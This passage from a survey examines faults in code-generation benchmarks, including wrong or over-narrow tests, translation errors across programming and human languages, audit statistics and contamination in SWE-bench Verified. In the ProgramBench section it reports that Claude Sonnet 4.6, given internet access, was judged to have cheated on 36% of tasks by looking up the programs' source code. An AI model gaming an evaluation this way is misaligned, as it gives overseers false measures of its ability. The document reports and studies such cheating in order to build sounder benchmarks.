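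Chou and colleagues write that even with the noise removed, the best model still has 43.0 points to gain. They got this figure by subtracting Claude Opus 4's score of 44.6 from 87.6, the highest score they think a perfect model could reach, and did not rescore the models without the faulty problems. On the sound problems alone, Claude Opus 4 would score 51% (44.6 out of 87.6) if it failed every faulty problem, and 37% if it passed them all. The true figure is probably near 51%, because most of the faults that the annotators described cause correct answers to be rejected.

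The column for problems solved by at least one model suggests that the annotators missed some faults. Across the six languages, 33.1% of problems were solved by none of the more than 30 models that Chou and colleagues tested. The faults that the annotators found can explain at most 12.4 points of that, which leaves at least 20.7 points of problems that people judged valid but no model solved. These must be a mixture of hard problems and undetected broken ones. The minimum is 30.8 points in JavaScript and only 9.9 in Java. It would have been useful to have a second annotator check these problems.

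AutoCodeBench-Lite, a version with 1,586 problems, leaves out any problem that the models solved fewer than two times in total. This makes it very unlikely to include a test that rejects every correct answer, but it also limits the set to problems that models of mid-2025 could already solve. Claude Opus 4 scored 64.5% on the Lite version, compared with 52.4% on the full set across all 20 languages.

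### Several solutions and a second test of every test

AutoCodeBench relied on one solution per problem. AutoBaxBuilder (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) uses four, written by different models, and keeps revising the tests and solutions until they are consistent with each other.

They extend BaxBench, a benchmark with 28 scenarios in which a model has to write the backend of a web application, the part that runs on the server. For each scenario, security experts wrote functional tests, which check that the application works, and exploits, which attack it and record which attacks succeed. An exploit might, for example, try to read files that a user should not see.

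In AutoBaxBuilder, GPT-5 invents a scenario and writes its specification, and then GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Coder each write a solution. Next, GPT-5 lists the specification's requirements and writes a test for each. When a solution fails a test, either one may be wrong, so GPT-5 checks both in two rounds. In the first, it repairs the solutions using only their execution logs, without seeing the tests, so that it cannot change a solution to fit a faulty test. In the second, it sees everything, judges each pair of test and solution, and combines these verdicts to decide whether to change the solution or the test. If no solution passes all the tests in the end, the pipeline drops the scenario.

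In one scenario, the service draws a small badge from a label, a value and a colour. GPT-5's first test required the badge's code to match one exact string. Several good solutions wrote the same attributes in a different order, so GPT-5 replaced the test with one that checks the badge's properties. McEval's AWK problem had the same fault as the first test.

The exploits must pass a stricter check. For each possible weakness, GPT-5 writes an exploit and runs it on a solution. It then writes a second version of the solution that either fixes the weakness or introduces it, working from a description of the weakness without looking at the exploit. The exploit is kept only if it succeeds against the vulnerable version and fails against the safe one. Some exploits also have a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgment, in which the program puts a random string in a file on the server and the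 attack counts only if it retrieves that string. For other weaknesses, GPT-5 decides which version is vulnerable, so a misunderstanding could go undetected.

### How well the generated tests agree with the experts' tests

Von Arx and colleagues had GPT-5 write new tests for BaxBench's 28 existing specifications, then graded the same model-written applications with both the experts' tests and the generated ones. GPT-5 had no web search, and its training data ended before BaxBench came out.

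The two sets of functional tests gave the same pass-or-fail result for 80.9% of the applications. They would have agreed on 50% if each had passed half of the applications at random. Despite the disagreements, both sets ranked the models in the same order.

Some of the disagreement came from the experts' mistakes. In the four scenarios with the weakest agreement, von Arx and colleagues found two wrong tests and two ambiguous specifications in BaxBench. In a scenario about converting images into an animation, the expert's test expected the length of each frame in seconds, but the library it used reports milliseconds, so the test passed only the few applications that had set the length wrongly. In another scenario, the specification implied that users must log in before they can register. GPT-5 took this literally and wrote a test that required it. The specification was at fault, but the generated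 test was wrong too, because a person would have seen that the requirement makes no sense.

The security comparison covered the 2,227 applications that passed both sets of functional tests. GPT-5's exploits marked more than twice as many applications insecure as the experts' exploits did, but missed 164 that the experts had caught. A large share of the misses involved passwords stored as plain text, which the experts found by looking in the database. GPT-5 did not check there. In 74% of the misses, GPT-5 had considered an exploit for the weakness but dropped it during the trials because it did not reliably separate safe from unsafe versions. A strict filter therefore also removes useful tests that a person might have repaired.

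More exploits could mean better coverage or more false alarms. One of the researchers read all 71 security tests and found one unsound. In six scenarios, the generated tests covered weaknesses that the experts had overlooked. A file-search application, for example, might pass the user's search words to the system's command line, where an attacker can add a command. The experts had tested only whether users could read files outside the permitted folder.

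Four people, three of them from the research team, also reviewed 12 randomly chosen scenarios, half from BaxBench and half newly generated. They rated 98% of the functional tests as correctly written and 97% of the exploits as sound. These are percentages of ratings, and each test received four, so the 164 ratings of functional tests cover 41 tests. For the six new specifications, 79% of ratings were "unambiguous", but all four reviewers agreed on only three of the six. They agreed in 7 of 31 cases on whether the exploits cover a weakness well. Incomplete descriptions were also the most common fault in AutoCodeBench, so in both projects the descriptions caused more trouble than the tests.

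The review also led von Arx and colleagues to leave a whole class of exploits out of their main results. These exploits tried to exhaust the server's memory, often by sending very many requests at once, which will slow down a well-written application too. At least one reviewer called every exploit of this kind unsound. Without human review, the faulty exploits would have lowered every model's security score.

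### Where the twelvefold saving comes from

von Arx and colleagues report that their method reduces human effort by a factor of 12. They put the time to build a scenario by hand at three hours and the time to check a generated one at 15 minutes, and 180 divided by 15 is 12. For the 40 new scenarios that they released as AutoBaxBench, this would mean 10 hours of checking in place of 120 hours of writing, plus less than $4 per scenario in model fees.

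Both times are round numbers, which suggests they are estimates rather than measurements. The comparison is also between writing a scenario and checking one, and it leaves out the time spent building the pipeline and fixing the problems reviewers find. The 12 reviewed scenarios had about six tests and exploits each, combined, so 15 minutes allows roughly two and a half minutes for each test or exploit, with no time left for the specification. That is enough to see whether a test makes sense, but hardly enough to write a second solution by hand. The detailed expert review covered six of the 40 new scenarios. The saving is probably large, but a team that wanted every scenario checked as carefully as those six should expect it to be less than a factor of 12.

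### An existing program as the oracle

In both pipelines so far, a model decides the correct output, directly or through its solutions. A model can instead write the tests and take the outputs from software that people already use. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, does this for 200 open-source programs, ranging from small command-line tools to the PHP interpreter and FFmpeg, which converts video and audio. An agent receives the user documentation and a compiled program, which it can run but not read. It has to write a new program that behaves the same way, in any language.

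A second agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes the tests beforehand. It can read the source code, the documentation and any existing tests. It runs the program on many inputs, records what the program prints or which files it creates, and turns each observation into a test. It also tracks which lines of the source code its tests reach and keeps writing tests for the rest.

This loop produces far more tests. When Yang and colleagues told the agent once to write a complete set of tests, it produced an average of about 28 per program. With the loop, the median was 750. The finished benchmark has almost 249,000 tests, about a fifth of which come from the projects' own test suites.

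The agent's tests cover 79.7% of a program's lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. This comparison is a little unfair to the developers, because many of their tests check internal parts of the program. On 12 projects with proper tests of the whole program, the developers' tests covered 66.1% of lines and the agent's covered 62.2%.

Suppose that in the median example the oracle is an old statistics program that prints 3 as the median of 1, 2, 3, 4. The generated test expects 3, as in AutoCodeBench, but here the agent rebuilding the program can run the original on the same list and see that it prints 3. Because the specification is to do what the original program does, its output is correct by definition, and the agent has to reproduce even its bugs.

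Wrong outputs are therefore rare in ProgramBench, and the bigger danger is tests that check too little. A model asked for many tests will write some that confirm only that the program did not crash, or that accept either of two outputs. Yang and colleagues wrote 21 rules to flag such tests automatically and had the agent rewrite them. One rule flags tests that look for text shorter than 15 characters, because almost any output might contain it. They also ran the tests on a dummy program that does nothing useful. The dummy passed 18.5% of the tests on average without the rules and 3.7% with them. They then deleted the tests that it still passed and any that the original program did not pass every time.

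AutoCodeBench has no equivalent of the dummy, which checks for false acceptance without needing a person or a second model. One would be easy to add.

### Tests that are correct and still unfair

A test can record the correct output and still check behaviour that a solver had no reasonable way to find. Yang and colleagues concede that some tests may target obscure behaviour, because the agent that writes the tests reads the source code and the agent that rebuilds the program does not. They count this as difficulty rather than a fault, since the solver could always have run the same command. They reviewed all 200 tasks and found no test that uses an undocumented option. They also picked out five programs where tiny rounding differences might decide a test, and found no such tests.

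Critics dispute the first finding. They point to seqtk, a tool for DNA sequence files, where the tests use two subcommands that the solver's documentation does not mention.

Even rare unfair tests would matter in ProgramBench, because a task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test, and the median task has 770 tests. If one test in a thousand were unfair, and the unfair tests were distributed at random, a task with 770 tests would have about a 46% chance (0.999^770) of containing none, so more than half of such tasks would be impossible to solve.

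Yang and colleagues tested nine models in May 2026, and none solved a single task completely. Claude Opus 4.7 nearly solved more tasks than any other model, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. A score of zero could result from very hard tasks or from a few unfair tests in each task, so the share of tests passed is more informative here. The leading models passed about half.

### ProgramBench Vetted

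The share of tests passed also has a weakness, which the vendor Vetto has tried to fix with *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 tasks built on the same idea as ProgramBench. The company says it audited the original release and designed its process to avoid duplicated tests, poor environments, tasks that an agent can cheat on, and unfairness.

Duplicate tests distort partial scores. Suppose 400 of a program's 770 tests check slightly different versions of its help text. An agent that copies the help text well then gets more than half the marks without rebuilding anything important. Duplicates don't affect whether a task counts as fully solved.

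While building the original, Yang and colleagues found that files left over from compiling the program gave away parts of its source code, so they moved the finished program into a separate, clean container. When they let agents use the internet, a majority of nine model judges concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had cheated on 36% of the tasks, mostly by looking up the program's source code. They then cut off internet access.

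Vetto uses five models to write tests for each program, in up to 15 separate attempts, and then merges tests that check the same behaviour. As in the original, a test must pass on the real program and fail on a dummy. Other models inspect the environment and the tests, repair what they can, and try to cheat. People choose the programs, settle unclear cases and decide which tasks to accept.

Vetto's business is building such tasks, so it benefits if people think the free original is unreliable, much as Datacurve benefited from its audit of SWE-Bench Pro. The faults Vetto describes are plausible, and the original's makers had run into two of the four themselves, but an estimate of how common they are in the original 200 tasks should come from someone with no commercial interest in the answer.

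The decision to leave unclear cases to people has better support. In the internet experiment, the nine judges were models from three families, and all read the same records of what each agent had done. For the three agents that cheated often, the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks. In one case, an agent had read the source code of third-party libraries that happened to be on the machine. Five judges called this cheating and four did not. Another model would not have settled the dispute, because the rules did not specify whether this was allowed.

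## Translating problems into other programming and human languages

ProgramBench takes its expected outputs from existing software, whereas translated benchmarks take whole problems from an existing benchmark, usually HumanEval. Translating HumanEval into Java requires converting the function signatures and the tests, because the answers will be Java programs. A Swahili version needs only the English sentences in the specification translated, and the Python tests work unchanged.

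A faulty conversion into Java tends to leave a test that rejects correct Java answers, while a faulty translation into Swahili leaves the test correct but makes the specification describe a different task.

### Converting signatures and tests by rule

In *MultiPL-E*, Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022) converted HumanEval and MBPP into 18 programming languages. The model under test writes the solutions, so they only had to translate each problem's signature, description and tests. They did this with 18 small conversion programs, ranging from 38 lines for Racket to 479 for Swift, rather than full translators between languages. Each new language also needs a script of about 20 lines to run its programs in the sandbox.

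Most HumanEval tests call the function on a fixed value and compare the result with another fixed value, so a converter mainly needs rules for writing numbers, strings, lists and similar data in the new language. Python's `[3, 1, 2, 4, 5]` becomes an array in JavaScript and a vector in C++. Python's `==` compares the contents of two lists, but JavaScript's checks whether they are the same object, so the converted JavaScript tests call a library function that compares the elements. Other rules replace Python terms in the problem description. For example, the Perl version changes "dictionary" to "hash" and "return True" to "return 1".

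Cassano and colleagues left out three problems whose specifications contain Python helper code, and replaced the random test inputs in two others with fixed ones. In some languages with strict types, they also lost up to five problems that accept values of any type. The other problems carry over as written, including their mistakes. One of their Perl examples still has HumanEval's typo, "is" for "if". The wrong worked example in the median problem, which gives 15.0 instead of 8.0, would likewise end up in all 18 languages unless somebody corrected the Python original first.

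The converter's smaller choices also affect the scores. Perl functions do not name their arguments, so the Perl converter adds a line that does. Without that line, Codex's pass rate fell by 8 points. Putting the description in a multi-line comment instead of single-line ones lowered Codex's score by 3.1 points in PHP and raised it by 1.9 in Racket. A gap of a few points between two languages may therefore come from the converter.

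### Types and reference solutions

Java and Swift require a type for every input and output, but many Python programs don't state any. The signature of HumanEval's median problem, for example, specifies only that the input is a list. In *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (2022), Athiwaratkun, Gouda and colleagues at Amazon inferred the missing types from the test values, choosing the most general type when the values were mixed. They used such rules to convert MBPP into MBXP and HumanEval into Multilingual HumanEval, covering 12 languages besides Python.

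The rule changes the task in the median problem. The Java function would return a decimal number because the expected outputs include 5.5, but it would accept only whole numbers because every test input is a list of whole numbers. An answer that first converts each element to a whole number would therefore be correct in Java, but it is wrong in Python, even though it passes the five tests.

MBXP and MultiPL-E also use different prompts. The original MBPP prompts included the tests used to grade the answer. For MultiPL-E, Cassano and colleagues removed those tests from the prompt and supplied a function signature instead. In Athiwaratkun and colleagues' Java example from MBXP, the prompt contains one worked example, `binomialCoeff(5, 2)` with the result 10, and the first test checks the same call and result.

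Athiwaratkun and colleagues also had a 13-billion-parameter model write reference solutions in the new languages. If a solution passes the converted tests, it is possible to pass them, though they may still not match the problem description.

For HumanEval-X, Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2023, *CodeGeeX*) rewrote the specification, solution and tests of all 164 HumanEval problems by hand in C++, Java, JavaScript and Go, which gives 820 versions with the Python originals. The solutions can also be used to test how well models translate programs from one language to another. Working by hand let them notice where a Python test no longer made sense. For example, Python's function for writing a number in binary puts "0b" in front of the digits and Java's does not, so they removed the prefix from the Java tests.

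### When the same expression gives a different result

A test copied unchanged into another language can reject a reasonable solution. Suppose a Python problem asks for "a function that divides a by b and returns a whole number". The reference solution is `a // b`, which rounds down, so one test expects -4 for the inputs -7 and 2, whose exact quotient is -3.5. A rule-based converter copies the -4 into the Java test, but Java's integer division rounds toward zero, so a solution that returns `a / b` gives -3 and fails.

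The natural Java answer is `a / b`, which rounds whole-number division towards zero, so -7 / 2 gives -3. The problem description allows either -3 or -4, but the copied test accepts only -4, so it falsely rejects the Java answer. With 7 and 2 both languages give 3, so a test set with only positive numbers would not show the difference.

The fix is to change the problem description. If it says "rounded down", then -4 is the right answer in every language, including Java. Changing the Java test to expect -3 would reject a solution that rounds down with `Math.floorDiv(a, b)`, which also fits the original description.

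Adapting every test to the target language would also cause errors. The remainder `-7 % 2` is 1 in Python and -1 in Java, so a Java function that counts odd numbers by checking whether `n % 2 == 1` will miss -7. Since -7 is odd in any language, this function should fail the copied test. Someone has to decide for each case whether the problem description or the programming language determines the expected result.

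Python rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 8.5 becomes 8, while C++, JavaScript and Swift round it to 9. Zheng and colleagues changed their tests to account for this difference. According to *SwiftEval* (Petrukha, Kurliak and Stulova, 2025), MultiPL-E kept Python's expected outputs in at least one problem that asks for the nearest integer.

### Counting the faults in Swift

Petrukha and colleagues at MacPaw, a Mac software company, examined the Swift versions of several translated benchmarks. Their counts are among the few published for a single language.

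| Swift problems from | What they found |
|---|---|
| HumanEval-XL | 27% use `AnyHashable` as an input type |
| MultiPL-E, HumanEval part | 8 problems that no model ever solved |
| MultiPL-E, MBPP part | critical faults with tuples in 10% |

`AnyHashable` is a Swift type that can hold almost any value. A function that receives a number as `AnyHashable` must convert it back before adding anything to it, which a Swift programmer would rarely have to do. The tuple problems are worse, since one requires a function that turns a list of any length into a tuple, which Swift does not allow because its tuples have a fixed size.

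Eight problems are about 5% of the HumanEval part, so even a perfect model might score no more than 95% there. The real limit could be higher, because an unsolved problem may just be hard, or lower, because a faulty problem may still accept some answers. One of the eight, though, was impossible to solve because it used a reserved Swift word as an argument name.

The faults in MultiPL-E and HumanEval-XL come from converting Python data into a language with stricter types, and a language model might well have avoided some of them. Petrukha and colleagues attribute the faults to translation by language models, but MultiPL-E uses rules to convert its code, and HumanEval-XL takes its code from Multilingual HumanEval.

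Their own solution was to have an experienced Swift engineer write 28 new problems. Many models did far worse on these than on HumanEval in Python. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, a small open model, fell from 78.6% to 17.5%, while GPT-4o fell only from 90.3% to 88.9%. Both the language and the problems changed, so it is unclear how much of the fall is due to Swift. The reported margins of about ±4 points are also too narrow. They match what 560 independent attempts would give, but the attempts were 20 tries at each of 28 problems. By the formula used for McEval, the choice of 28 problems alone could add a margin of up to 18 points.

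Other checks look for tests that accept too much. *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026) checked the tests for 544 MultiPL-E problems and found none that accepted a function with an empty body or one that only returned a default value. Three problems gave different results on repeated runs. The same study discarded 49 of 230 problems from CoderEval, a benchmark of functions from existing projects, including 20 whose own solutions failed the tests. MultiPL-E's short, fixed tests are evidently stable, but checking them with empty functions cannot reveal tests that reject correct answers.

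Some failures come from the test setup. *Beyond Translation Accuracy* (2026) covers 6,164 programs that models had translated between languages. About 600 of GPT-4o's translations failed at first, and the researchers inspected 150 of these, checking compiler options, library links and converted tests while leaving the code unchanged. Only one person read each failure, so agreement between readers could not be measured. A benchmark with a reference solution in the target language, which MultiPL-E lacks, can catch such setup faults early because the solution will fail too.

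### Does translation reduce variety?

Chai and colleagues, who introduced McEval, object that translating problems from Python reduces the variety of the data. In one sense this is true, because MultiPL-E's HumanEval part repeats the same 160 or so tasks in 18 languages, while McEval has about 50 mostly different problems in each language. Translation also cannot produce problems about features Python lacks, such as Swift's protocols or AWK's way of processing files.

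The lost variety matters for scoring only if it changes which models look good. Chai and colleagues compared 13 open models' MultiPL-E scores, taken from a public leaderboard, with the same models' McEval scores in the 11 languages that both sets cover. Across all the languages together, models that did well on one set also did well on the other, but in Python alone the scores diverged. The Python problems in MultiPL-E are the untranslated originals, so if translation were causing the disagreement, it should appear in the other ten languages instead.

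Chai and colleagues attribute the divergence to the simplicity of the Python problems. The scores of two models suggest contamination as another possible cause. Petrukha and colleagues report that Nxcode-CQ, with 7 billion parameters, scored 86.6% on HumanEval, ahead of DeepSeek Coder 33B with 79.3%. On McEval, DeepSeek Coder 33B was ahead, with 56.0% against 44.0% on the Python problems and 54.3% against 44.7% over all 40 languages. Easy problems would raise both models' scores but would not obviously put the weaker model ahead, whereas training on HumanEval or very similar problems could. Petrukha and colleagues cite an estimate that 8–18% of HumanEval overlaps with two public training sets.

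This is only one pair, and 12 points on McEval's Python set is six problems. The agreement across languages is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the 13 models differ so much in strength that almost any sensible test would rank them similarly. Nobody has shown that a translated set and a newly written one agree on which of two good models is better.

### Translated problems in AutoCodeBench

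Chou and colleagues produced the problems for 14 of AutoCodeBench's 20 languages by having a model translate spare problems from Python, Java, JavaScript, Shell and C++. The table shows five of the language pairs, with scores for Claude Opus 4, the best model in their comparison.

| Translated from | Into | Score in the source language | Score in the new language | New-language problems that at least one model solved |
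|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Elixir | 40.3% | 80.3% | 97.5% |
| Python | Julia | 40.3% | 55.5% | 78.0% |
| Java | Kotlin | 55.9% | 72.5% | 89.5% |
| Shell | Perl | 51.6% | 44.5% | 64.5% |
| C++ | Rust | 44.1% | 38.7% | 61.3% |

Claude Opus 4 scored about twice as high in Elixir as in Python, even though Elixir is much less common, because the Elixir problems are easier. Other models also scored higher in Elixir, with GPT-4o at 62.6% versus 33.7% in Python and the tiny Qwen3-1.7B at 20.7% versus 16.8%. The Elixir problems are translations of spare Python problems, so they differ from those in the Python set.

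The pipeline's difficulty filter, which drops every problem that a weak model always solves, may explain much of this. If the filter ran on the translated problems, it would have kept easy Elixir problems while dropping easy Python ones, because a weak model makes mistakes in an uncommon language even when the task is simple. The Python score is also low because some problems are faulty. Annotators judged 16.5% of the Python problems invalid.

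In the Elixir column, 97.5% of the translated problems were solved by at least one model, so at most 2.5% can have a test that rejects every answer. This is reassuring about the translation into Elixir, but it doesn't show whether any tests accept wrong answers, and no annotator checked the translated problems.

Errors in translated tests often come from the original program. *CodeChemist* (2025) presents a method that helps models write code in less common languages. The model writes a Python program, and the program's recorded outputs become tests for code in the other language. Most of the wrong tests came from wrong Python programs. When a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters got the Python program wrong, it also failed in Lua in 91% of cases on one benchmark and 97% on another. So translating a model's solution into a second language and comparing the outputs is a poor check on the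 original.

MultiPL-E's main advantage is that it has the same problems in different languages, which makes it possible to compare a model's Python with its Elixir. On its HumanEval problems, Codex solved 45.9% in Python and 2.3 points more in JavaScript, a difference small enough to be chance. McEval uses different problems for each language, so it could not support that comparison, however carefully people wrote the problems.

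### Translating the description into another human language

*HumanEval-XL* (Peng, Chai and Li, 2024) offers HumanEval's problems in 23 human languages and 12 programming languages. GPT-4 translated each description into the other human languages and then back into English. This back-translation lets people check text in a language they cannot read by comparing the new English with the original.

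Peng and colleagues made the comparison with BERTScore, which uses a language model to represent each word as a list of numbers, matches every word in one text to the most similar word in the other, and averages the similarities. A translation needed a score above 0.95. If GPT-4 failed three times, they discarded the problem. They also read a random sample and corrected the faults they found.

HumanEval-XL keeps only 80 problems, about half of HumanEval. Multiplying 80 by 23 human languages and 12 programming languages gives the advertised 22,080 prompts, but a model that knows all the languages well is still solving the same 80 tasks. Requiring every problem to exist in every language eliminates many problems. If each translation failed 3% of the time, independently of the others, only about 51% of the problems (0.97^22) would remain in all 22 languages other than English.

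Chai and colleagues label HumanEval-XL "Hand-Written" in a table comparing it with McEval. The label probably comes from a table in Peng and colleagues' HumanEval-XL paper, but that paper's method section contradicts it. GPT-4 translated the problems into other human languages, and the versions in other programming languages came from Multilingual HumanEval, which used rules to produce them. Only the original English problems in Python are hand-written. The label is correct for the similarly named HumanEval-X.

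Peng and colleagues sorted the languages into three groups by how much text exists in them, and GPT-4's scores hardly varied between the groups. Its average pass rate in Python was 78.5% in the group with the most text, 78.8% in the middle group and 77.6% in the group with the least. These differences are smaller than the 1.25 points that a single problem is worth. Individual languages varied more, from 71.3% in Greek to 81.3% in Vietnamese, a difference of eight problems. The filter had already removed the descriptions that GPT-4 found hard to translate, so the gaps may be smaller than on the full set. GPT-4 may also have gained from reading its own translations.

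### Checking machine translations against people's

*mHumanEval* (Raihan, Anastasopoulos and Zampieri, 2024) covers all 164 problems in each of 204 languages. GPT-4o, Google Translate and Meta's translation model NLLB together produced up to 13 candidate translations of each problem description. Raihan and colleagues scored each candidate with BERTScore, computed on its back-translation, and with CometKiwi, a model trained on human ratings that evaluates a translation against its source. They kept the candidate with the highest average of the two scores. CometKiwi did not cover 104 of the languages, so for those they used BERTScore alone.

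Volunteers with a background in computing also translated all 164 HumanEval descriptions into their native languages, without pay, and experienced programmers checked the results. These translations cover 14 languages; the paper's count of 15 includes English. The human and machine translations' scores differed by about 0.02 on BERTScore and 0.03 on CometKiwi, and the annotators reported no serious problems with technical terms. Raihan and colleagues conclude that the two are of similar quality, because HumanEval's descriptions use little specialised vocabulary.

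This conclusion rests on translation scores rather than pass rates, and one wrong word can ruin a problem while barely changing an average score. In an example from the paper's error analysis, "prime number" was translated into Zulu, one of the 14 languages, as a phrase meaning roughly "primary number", and GPT-4o wrote a program that finds significant digits. A translator could make this mistake when translating into Zulu and reverse it when translating back, and the English texts would match perfectly. Better evidence would come from running the same models on the human and machine translations and counting the problems where only one version led to a correct program.

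Pass rates fall as translation quality falls. GPT-4o solved 87% of the 500 best-scoring descriptions and 48% of the 500 worst, and GPT-3.5 fell from 76% to 21%. But the best descriptions come from languages such as Spanish and the worst from languages with very little text online, so a model may fail because the translation is bad or because it doesn't know the language. Sinhala and Telugu, two of the less well-resourced languages with human translations, would be good choices for separating the two causes.

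The paper's averages for other programming languages need checking before anyone relies on them. From Python to Java, the pass rate drops by 8.8 to 9.0 points for all six models, which looks more like a fixed deduction than six separate measurements. GPT-4o falls from 73.8% to 65.0%, and WizardCoder, a much weaker model, from 9.8% to 0.9%. Faulty Java tests could not easily explain this. They would lower a strong model's pass rate by more points than a weak model's, because the weak model would have failed most of those problems anyway.

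A model can also score well on a poorly translated problem. Peng and colleagues translated only the descriptions and left the function names in English, so a model that sees `def median(l: list)` can infer what to write even if the description is nonsense. *LangBridge* (2024), a study of models in less common languages, includes a version of HumanEval that GPT-4 translated into Swahili, Bengali, Punjabi, Telugu and Urdu. It renames every function "func" to make the models depend on the text. The worked examples still reveal part of the task, since anyone who sees that 3, 1, 2, 4, 5 should give 3 can make a reasonable guess.

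Writing problems directly in the target language avoids translation errors but not other errors. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) reports an audit of IndicIFEval, a non-programming benchmark that tests whether models follow instructions in Indian languages. The audit found substantially more problems among the prompts written by native authors than among the translated ones. Many of the faults were in the grading programs, which sometimes checked for something the prompt did not require, ignored one of its conditions, or failed when the same letter was stored in different ways.

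## Measuring how many problems are wrong

AutoCodeBench's annotators judged 87.6% of sampled problems valid after reading a model's opinion of each one. Petrukha and colleagues counted Swift problems that no model had ever solved. These results can't be compared, because the two teams looked for different faults and chose their problems differently.

An audit therefore has to start with a definition of a sound problem. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. By that definition, false rejections and false acceptances both make a task faulty. Auditors have to look for false rejections among the answers that failed and false acceptances among those that passed. To find false acceptances, *TestJack* (2026) describes an agent that takes one passing answer, looks for parts of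 its code that no test runs, and writes new tests to expose any mistakes there. A second agent then decides which of the new tests the specification supports.

### The steps of an audit

The auditors draw a random sample from the whole benchmark, with every problem equally likely to be chosen. Checking the problems that models fail most often finds more faults per hour, but the share of faulty problems among them doesn't apply to the rest of the benchmark.

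At least two reviewers then judge each sampled problem independently. They should try to solve it from the specification before reading the reference solution. A third person settles disagreements, and the auditors publish how many there were.

Finally, they report the share of faulty problems with an interval. If 12 of 100 sampled problems are faulty, the estimate is 12%. The usual interval for such shares, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

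(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share found, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it runs from 7% to 20%. The simpler formula used for McEval's pass rates would give 6% to 18%, and it breaks down for very small shares. If the auditors found no faults at all, it would give a margin of zero, while Wilson's formula still allows up to 3.7%. Narrowing the interval to about three points either way would take roughly 450 problems.

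The number of disagreements is useful too. Suppose two reviewers each call 12 of the 100 problems faulty, and 8 problems are on both lists. They agree on 92 problems, but two people who each picked 12 problems at random would agree on about 79, because most problems would be on neither list. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, (0.92 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79), which is about 0.62.

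The overlap also suggests how many faults both reviewers missed. The second reviewer caught 8 of the first one's 12, or two thirds. If the 12 faults the second reviewer found are also two thirds of all the faults, there are 18 in total. The two reviewers found 16 between them, so two are undiscovered. This estimate only works if the reviewers miss faults independently. If both of them read the same misleading explanation first, they will miss the same faults, and the estimate will be too low.

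An audit result also goes out of date, because a task that worked on release day can break when a software package, website or public API changes. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and lists this "task drift" among the defects.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix. The tests come with the pull request that fixed the issue, the change a developer submitted for review. One set of tests must fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. A second set must pass both before and after, to check that the agent broke nothing else.

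In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one independently. They looked for overly specific tests, ambiguous issue texts, and tests that failed because of the machine they ran on. OpenAI kept 500 tasks, which became SWE-bench Verified.

By early 2026, progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

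| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on one particular implementation ("narrow") | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features the issue does not mention ("wide") | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows the first fault. The issue is a request for pylint's diagram generator to read type hints, the notes in Python code that give a variable's type. The developer who fixed it wrote a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but that name does not appear in the issue. If an agent's solution has no function with that name, the tests fail with an import error before checking any of the agent's code.

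The second fault appears in a task from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod` finds the numbers whose n-th power leaves a given remainder after division by p. The issue given to models is that the function misses the root 0 when the remainder is zero. But the developer's pull request fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

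### Why 59.4% is not the rate for the whole set

The 138 tasks are 27.6% of Verified, and OpenAI chose them because a strong model kept failing them. Tests that reject correct answers can make a model fail, so this selection favors tasks with such tests. Applying the 59.4% figure to all 500 tasks would therefore overestimate how many are flawed.

The audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are faulty, even if the other 362 are all sound. If 5% of those 362 were also faulty, the total would be 20%. None of their tests can reject every correct answer, because o3 solved those tasks reliably. But they could still reject some correct answers, and tests that accept wrong answers would make a task look easy and so keep it out of the audit.

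Weak tests are common. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that writes plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to catch them. It strengthened the tests of 251 of the 500 tasks, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches, about a fifth. The top five agents' pass rates fell by an average of 14.6 points. Some of the rejected patches may have been correct, because a generated test can be too strict, like the badge test that GPT-5 wrote for AutoBaxBuilder. Still, an audit that started from o3's failures could not have revealed much of this weakness in the tests.

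### When a model remembers the answer

Contamination can hide a faulty test, because a model trained on the original fix can pass the test using details that the issue leaves out. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of Django introduced it.

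To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every Verified task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to draw out what the other model had memorized. One model judge rated each reply, and another checked whether GPT-5 had given away the answer in the worst cases. People then reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published.

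All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from the code that a fix had removed. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, described the issue and returned the corrected line of code. Knowing Django well would not be enough to do this, because the model also had to know which issue the identifier referred to. But OpenAI does not report how many tasks each model remembered, so the probe shows that contamination exists but not how much it raises scores.

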